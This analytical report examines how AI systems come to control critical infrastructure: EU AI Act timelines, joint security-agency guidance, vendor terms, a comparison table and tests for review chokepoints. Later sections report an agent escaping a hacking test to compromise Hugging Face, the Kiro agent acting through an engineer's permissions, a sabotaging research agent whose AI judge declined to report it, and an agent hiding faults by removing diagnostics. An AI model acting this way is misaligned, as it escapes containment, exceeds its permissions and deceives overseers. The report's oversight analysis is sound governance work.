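None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The 2027 date covers the infrastructure category. The requirements will apply to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU says it delayed the requirements because the technical standards are late and national governments have been slow to set up the bodies that will oversee the act.

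Under the 2024 act, the requirements apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. An operator that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. Cuatrecasas reports that the amendments clarify who can benefit from this exemption.

Learned systems make this grace period harder to apply. Grid Mind's developers retrained it twice a week, and a supplier would have a strong incentive to call such retraining routine maintenance. If regulators accept that, a controller could behave completely differently after a few years and still count as the old system.

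### Advice from nine security agencies

The most practical rules are in the non-binding guidance that CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. The agencies advise operators to "limit active control" of operational technology by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly. They also conclude that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because such models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

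The agencies advise operators to limit AI's control rather than avoid it. Hwaseong and Yokkaichi both let AI adjust equipment without approval of each action, but restrict when or how it can act. The agencies don't specify how much restriction is enough, so an operator could set very loose limits and still claim to follow the advice.

More usefully, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds, separate sensors or changes in the state of the plant to decide when a person must step in while AI is changing the control logic. For the cooling pump, the model could move the setpoint freely between 23 and 25 °C but need approval to go outside that range, or to do anything when two temperature sensors disagree by more than a degree. If approval were needed twice a day, the operator would have two decisions to consider instead of 288.

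The advice on language models is harder to fit with recent practice. Joo and Kim's language-model agents controlled a working air-handling plant, but the agents only had to reach a target temperature or humidity within limits that a separate program enforced, so they arguably weren't making safety decisions. The distinction between routine control and safety decisions is less clear in a water plant, where the chlorine dose affects both cost and health.

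#### Before the system goes live

The agencies ask operators to consider first whether they need AI or could use an established method instead. In a fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and sets its requirements in advance, including 25 percent less downtime and few false alarms. In a separate example about monitoring a predictive maintenance system, the AI has read-only access to the plant's data. Neither example involves AI that controls equipment, which may mean that the agencies are more comfortable with uses like these.

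Testing should begin on purpose-built test equipment, then move to realistic systems that include some of the actual hardware, and only then to the live plant. The agencies recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and planning how staff would bypass or replace an AI that fails. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI without giving it permanent access to the plant, so an operator who follows this advice closely will have fewer AI systems in control.

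The agencies also recommend that logs identify the AI separately from any human user, which would have helped in the Kiro case. If an agent works through an engineer's credentials, the log may show only that the engineer deleted a server, and investigators have to rely on people's memories to find out whether the engineer or the agent decided to do it.

The agencies acknowledge that most international technical standards for AI are designed for office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that plants require. They also acknowledge that an AI's decisions can be hard to trace well enough to satisfy an auditor. An operator therefore can't follow the guidance carefully just by buying a certified product.

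### Contracts and developers' terms

An operator may also acquire AI unintentionally. According to the joint guidance, some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work. A buyer may therefore introduce AI through an ordinary purchase, perhaps thinking they are only replacing an old controller.

The agencies therefore want buyers to put several terms in their contracts:

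- The vendor must disclose which features use AI and where the models run.
- It must tell the buyer if it finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- The contract must set out when AI features can be switched on or off, and the operator must control the switch.

The agencies also tell buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant link to the vendor's cloud. A large utility can probably get most of these terms, but a small water company that buys a standard product may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

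AI developers also set their own conditions, and a few have addressed infrastructure directly. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3, a family of models that customers can download and run themselves, prohibits using the models to operate critical infrastructure. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 were less strict, forbidding customers to automate high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review. Developers revise these terms often, so an operator needs to check them when it signs up and again whenever they change.

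As written, Meta's ban is stricter than any of the four public rules, but it is very hard to enforce. A utility that has downloaded the model can run it on a computer inside the plant, where Meta cannot see what the model controls. Meta would probably learn of a breach only from an accident, an employee or a published paper.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see more of how it is used, but not necessarily enough to tell what it controls. A request to set the supply air to 14 °C looks the same whether it is for a hospital, a student's simulation or an empty office. OpenAI's condition also depends on what counts as high-stakes and what counts as human review, since an operator who glances at a screen for twenty seconds could claim to have reviewed the decision.

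Enforcing the developer's terms could itself be dangerous. The simplest penalty is to close the customer's account, which would cut off the model while it was running the plant. An operator that had followed the joint guidance would switch to conventional control and keep the plant running. But an operator that had ignored both the guidance and the terms might have no working fallback. The developer would then have to decide whether to leave a prohibited controller running while the staff learned to manage without it.

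## The decisions compared

The table gives answers to the six questions for the main cases. "Unknown" means that nobody appears to have published the answer.

| Case | What it could change | Limits | Who decided | Prior review | Who could stop it, and the fallback | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling, 2018 | Cooling settings | Operators' rules, plus a check by local controls | Unknown | No outside review known | Operators; conventional rules | Unknown |
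| Two commercial buildings | Cooling settings | 59 constraints on actions | Trane | Developers' own tests | Trane or the developers; rule-based controller | Published trial results |
| S Line grid scheme, 2011 | Generators and one line | Fixed thresholds | Imperial Irrigation District | San Diego's utility, for its own network only | Nobody in the time available | Enough for a federal inquiry |
| Grid Mind, 2019 | Probably nothing directly; it calculated voltage setpoints | Power-flow check | State Grid's Jiangsu subsidiary | No independent review known | Existing voltage control kept running | Unknown |
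| Xinchang dispatch agent, 2026 | Hydropower units and five power lines | Unknown | State Grid Zhejiang | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Genie, 2025 | Nothing directly; it selects information | Staff process every request | CAISO | CAISO's staff tested each agent | Staff; searching by hand | Unknown |
| Hornsdale bidding | Battery output and reserve offers | Owner's settings, market price limits | The battery's owner | AEMO, for the battery but apparently not the bidding software | Unknown | Bids, with reasons for changes |
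| Hwaseong water plant | Chemical doses, valves, speeds | Runs only within a water-quality range | K-water | No outside review known | Shift staff, by hand | Unknown |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant | Two valves | Fixed rules, separate shutdown equipment | JSR, with Yokogawa | The companies' own engineers and operators | Operators, by hand | Unknown |
| Google Autopilot | Jobs' memory, processor limits and task numbers | Owners' bounds, team quotas | Job owners, later Google by default | Google's staged tests | Job owners; manual limits | Unknown |
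| Amazon's DNS automation, October 2025 | Database addresses | One age check | Unknown | Unknown | Engineers; manual repair | Public technical account |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Reportedly a production environment | An engineer's permissions | An engineer, perhaps without noticing | None apparent | Unknown | Unpublished internal report |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Stock orders | None that could stop the router | Knight | Compliance staff, who missed the router | Staff, without written instructions | Unread emails, trade data |
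| Nasdaq's M-ELO, 2023 | A wait of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds | Fixed range and step size | Nasdaq | SEC, which could refuse | Unknown who; fixed 12-millisecond wait | Every model version |
| Robinhood agents, 2026 | Investments in one account | Money in the account | Each customer | None known | The customer | Notice of each trade |

Published accounts usually name an organisation rather than a person, so it is hard to tell who could have blocked a deployment. Nasdaq's system is the only one in the table whose control logic an outside regulator could have rejected before launch.

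More details are missing for the Xinchang pilot than for any other decision here, although it may have gone further than any other learned system in this comparison in controlling a working power grid. Xinhua Silk Road reported that on 12 June 2026, as solar output surged in the Chinese county, a dispatch agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five local lines operated. It reported that the agent responded "instantly", so an operator probably didn't approve its actions first, but it didn't mention limits, a fallback or a reviewer. An expert told Dialogue Earth that AI mostly assists people with dispatch in China, where reliability is the grid's first priority and the law doesn't yet establish who is responsible for an AI tool's errors. Xinchang may be an exception to this general practice.

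### Four tests for a chokepoint

A step where someone could refuse is a good chokepoint only if it passes four tests:

- The decision can't go round it.
- It comes before the system has control.
- The reviewer has enough information to judge the system and the power to refuse it.
- It applies again when the system changes.

The North American standard for grid protection schemes comes closest to passing all four. An owner needs the coordinator's approval even to retire a scheme, and NERC always treats starting one without resolving the coordinator's objections as a severe violation. Coordinators must also keep a database that includes each scheme's latest approval date. New York's inventory of AI in utilities has no approval dates because the systems don't need approval.

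The candidates below are ranked from strongest to weakest. The ranking is a judgement based mainly on whether a decision can avoid the step altogether.

| Candidate | Hard to avoid? | Before control? | Informed reviewer with power to refuse? | Applies again after changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | Yes, if a rule covers the system | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Grant of write access | Yes, except by intrusion | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
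| Wider operating limits | Partly | Before the wider control | Sometimes | Yes |
| Market registration | Yes | Yes | For equipment, not bidding software | Not at Hornsdale |
| Switch from advice to closed-loop control | No | Yes | Usually only insiders | No |
| Software and model updates | No | Before the new version acts | Rarely | Yes |
| Purchase and contract | No | Usually | Power, but little information | Only if the contract says so |
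| Developers' terms | No | Yes | No | No |

### Regulators and market operators

Regulatory approval ranks first because the reviewer is outside the organisation that benefits. The SEC's review of Nasdaq's model led to more disclosure and more testing before launch. The main weakness is that owners can avoid review by choosing a classification that doesn't require it, as Southern California Edison did with its San Onofre "safety net" and a European supplier might by presenting its controller as a way to save energy.

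The grid standard also fits learned systems poorly in one respect. When an owner changes a scheme, the coordinator only has to review the proposed changes and a summary of what the scheme already did. That saves time when an engineer edits one condition in a rule, but after retraining, the coordinator would have to review the whole neural network.

Market registration gave AEMO real authority over the Hornsdale battery. The battery could charge at 80 MW, but Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Year 2 Technical and Market Impact Case Study* (2023) gives a limit of 63 MW for one service that responds within six seconds when the grid's frequency is too high. AEMO took the permissible droop settings into account when it set this limit. However, Tesla's 2019 firmware update changed the droop without a new review, and registration apparently never covered the bidding software.

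### Access and limits

Every system that acts directly needs write access, whether its owner bought it, built it or received it in an update. Where no regulator has a say, granting that access is therefore the best candidate for the decision that gives the system control. Trane had the power to grant it in the two commercial buildings. Kiro is a counterexample, because it apparently inherited an engineer's permissions rather than being granted its own.

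If each agent had its own account, somebody would have to decide what that agent may do. The access could also expire after, say, 90 days unless renewed, because otherwise it can outlast the software version that justified it. A model that changed as often as Grid Mind would still need automatic tests between renewals.

Operating limits can also widen after a deployment is approved. The Chinese data centre managed this well by handing over its cooling units in stages, with a chance to refuse each time. Google hasn't said who would approve wider limits for its cooling system.

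*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) warns that an AI system's authority can grow through changes that each look reasonable. If a manager raises the cooling pump's 26 °C ceiling by half a degree every quarter, the ceiling reaches 30 °C after two years. A reviewer should therefore compare each request with both the original limit and the current one.

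The switch from advice to closed-loop control is a natural time for a review. At Yokkaichi, engineers had six months of recommendations to judge before the AI moved the valves itself. But some systems start with direct control, and others have no clear point at which they switch. According to Neoen, the same tool might fill in minor details of a trader's bid or, with different settings, prepare much more of it. Fluence adds that a trader often triggers an automatic rebid by changing a setting.

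Both companies oppose labelling bids as automated, and they are probably right that the regulator would learn little from the label. It is easier to give a clear answer to the narrower question of whether a bid can reach AEMO before anyone at the battery's owner has had a chance to check it. The AER already considers an arrangement that allows this riskier.

### Updates, purchases and terms of use

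An update can change everything a reviewer approved. Google's staged introduction of new Autopilot methods shows that an organisation can check updates well when it controls both the software and the machines. Hornsdale and Knight show the harm that can follow when nobody checks the result of an update. Internal testing evidently wasn't enough at Hornsdale in 2019, though Neoen says that robust internal testing is already standard for bidding software, which may be true now.

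A buyer can refuse anything before signing a contract, but many deployments don't require a new purchase. Google developed its cooling system in-house. CAISO already used other software from Genie's supplier, which made Genie easier to add, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The supplier still spent several months consulting more than 200 CAISO staff, but not because a purchasing rule required it. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still describes the work as a pilot.

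Staff can also start using AI tools that their employer never approved. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI security in critical infrastructure, calls this "shadow AI". Contracts are still worth negotiating, mainly because they can give the buyer the right to refuse later updates.

Developers' terms rank last because, as with Meta's ban on infrastructure uses of Llama 3, the developer often can't see what its model controls.

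### When an AI system takes control

All of these steps depend on somebody giving the system its control, but a capable agent may break in instead. DeBardeleben describes a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking ability through a previously unknown flaw in the test environment. It then compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without ever making an access request that the company could have refused. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

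DeBardeleben replies that human choices still shaped the incident. OpenAI told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse such tasks, and relied on containment that failed. A reviewer could have demanded stronger containment before the test. This is fair, but that review would take place at the AI developer, where the owner of a waterworks has no say.

The owner can still make control harder to seize. One-way gateways and separate safety systems constrain intruders as well as approved controllers, and an owner who never opens a command path for AI leaves intruders one fewer path to attack. Defences that rely on software to enforce a limit would be weak against an agent that can find unknown flaws, because it might attack that software, so separate hardware is safer. The objection is therefore right that reviewing delegation decisions can't replace security, especially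 against the most capable systems.

### When operators approve everything

An operator who accepts every recommendation has given up control without anybody deciding that they should. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant relies on information that an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action. The operator formally makes the decision, but is short of time and accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure.

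An organisation can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether operators are catching bad recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer and one who rejects 30 at random both accept 970, but the random reviewer catches only about one of the bad ones. The organisation could check by including known bad recommendations in training exercises and counting how many the operators catch. If they miss most of them, the organisation should review the system as though it controlled the equipment directly.

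A second AI system might check the first system's decisions better than a tired operator, as Anthropic's tests on dangerous commands suggest. But it could share the first system's faults. DeBardeleben cites an Anthropic simulation in which a research agent sabotaged work it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report it because the judge shared the agent's objection. A conventional calculation, like the power-flow check on Grid Mind's setpoints, would be more independent.

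Better records would also show when people are losing control. The AER suggests that battery owners record the triggers, thresholds and standing instructions behind automated bids. A control room could record each recommendation, how long the operator took to decide on it, and whether they changed it. Managers should investigate if decisions that once took three minutes start taking ten seconds.

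Even when nobody is really checking the advice, advisory mode prevents the system from acting faster than a person can. Knight's losses would have grown far more slowly if someone had needed to enter each order.

### What review costs

Owners who stop to review their software may lose business to those who don't. According to RenewEconomy, a large Australian battery without a bidding platform would be "hopelessly outcompeted" or need a large team of traders. Neoen argues that outside requirements to certify and test the software would be a significant burden and make it harder to respond to a changing market.

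Approving every bid separately would be impractical, but one review of the software can cover all the bids it later makes. Competition is a better argument against voluntary review, because an owner who chooses to do one takes on a cost that competitors can avoid. Requiring every owner to do the review removes most of that disadvantage.

The loss from delay depends on what the system does. Suppose a learned controller would cut the electricity use of a 600-kilowatt cooling plant by 30 percent. A four-month review, the time the grid standard allows, would lose about 525 megawatt-hours of savings, worth roughly $32,000 at $60 per megawatt-hour. That seems a reasonable price for avoiding a serious failure in a large data centre, particularly if one review can cover several similar plants.

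Delay does more harm when a change would fix a fault or prevent an accident. If Tesla had needed to wait four months for approval to restore Hornsdale's droop setting, the battery would have under-delivered for about twice as long. NERC avoids part of this problem by letting owners correct errors in a scheme's logic without new approval. Other rules could let owners tighten a limit or restore an approved setting immediately. The rules should be stricter about returning to an old software version, because Knight's engineers made things worse by doing that.

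### From fixed rules to general-purpose agents

Some of the most informative cases, including the S Line scheme, Knight's router and Amazon's DNS automation, involved fixed rules. Their lessons about limits also apply to learned systems, because disconnecting a generator has the same effect on the grid whether a relay or a neural network does it. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that discusses putting conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

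The older cases are a weaker guide to reviewing a system's logic, because a learned system can find strategies that nobody wrote down. Gamble and Gao report that Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's data-centre operators, said it was "amazing" to see the AI use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. This saved energy, but a reviewer who had watched the system only in summer would not have expected it. Reviewers should test a learned system across seasons where they can, and approve only limits that would be safe if the system used their full range.

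General-purpose agents are even harder to review. Nasdaq's model can only lengthen or shorten a wait, but nobody can list everything an agent might do with an engineer's account. DeBardeleben imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the diagnostic that reveals the fault, and its permissions might allow both. Similarly, an agent at a plant could clear an alarm by raising the alarm threshold. The reviewer therefore has to ask which permissions would let the agent cause a problem or hide one.

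An employee's permissions are also a poor guide to the permissions an AI agent should have. DeBardeleben points out that people know misconduct could damage their careers, while an AI system has no career to protect. An employer relies partly on that deterrent when it gives an engineer broad access.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation from other systems, a way to undo changes, and human approval for some actions. The Korean air-handling trial used several of these measures successfully, but only on one plant.

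Research on how agents might disrupt connected infrastructure is also limited. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and found 157 relevant to new abilities for attack and defence, but only 23 relevant to how failures spread between systems. The older cases help most with understanding how failures spread, because the 2011 blackout and Amazon's October outage both involved harmful interactions between automatic systems. An owner should therefore test an agent alongside the other automation it will run with before giving it control.
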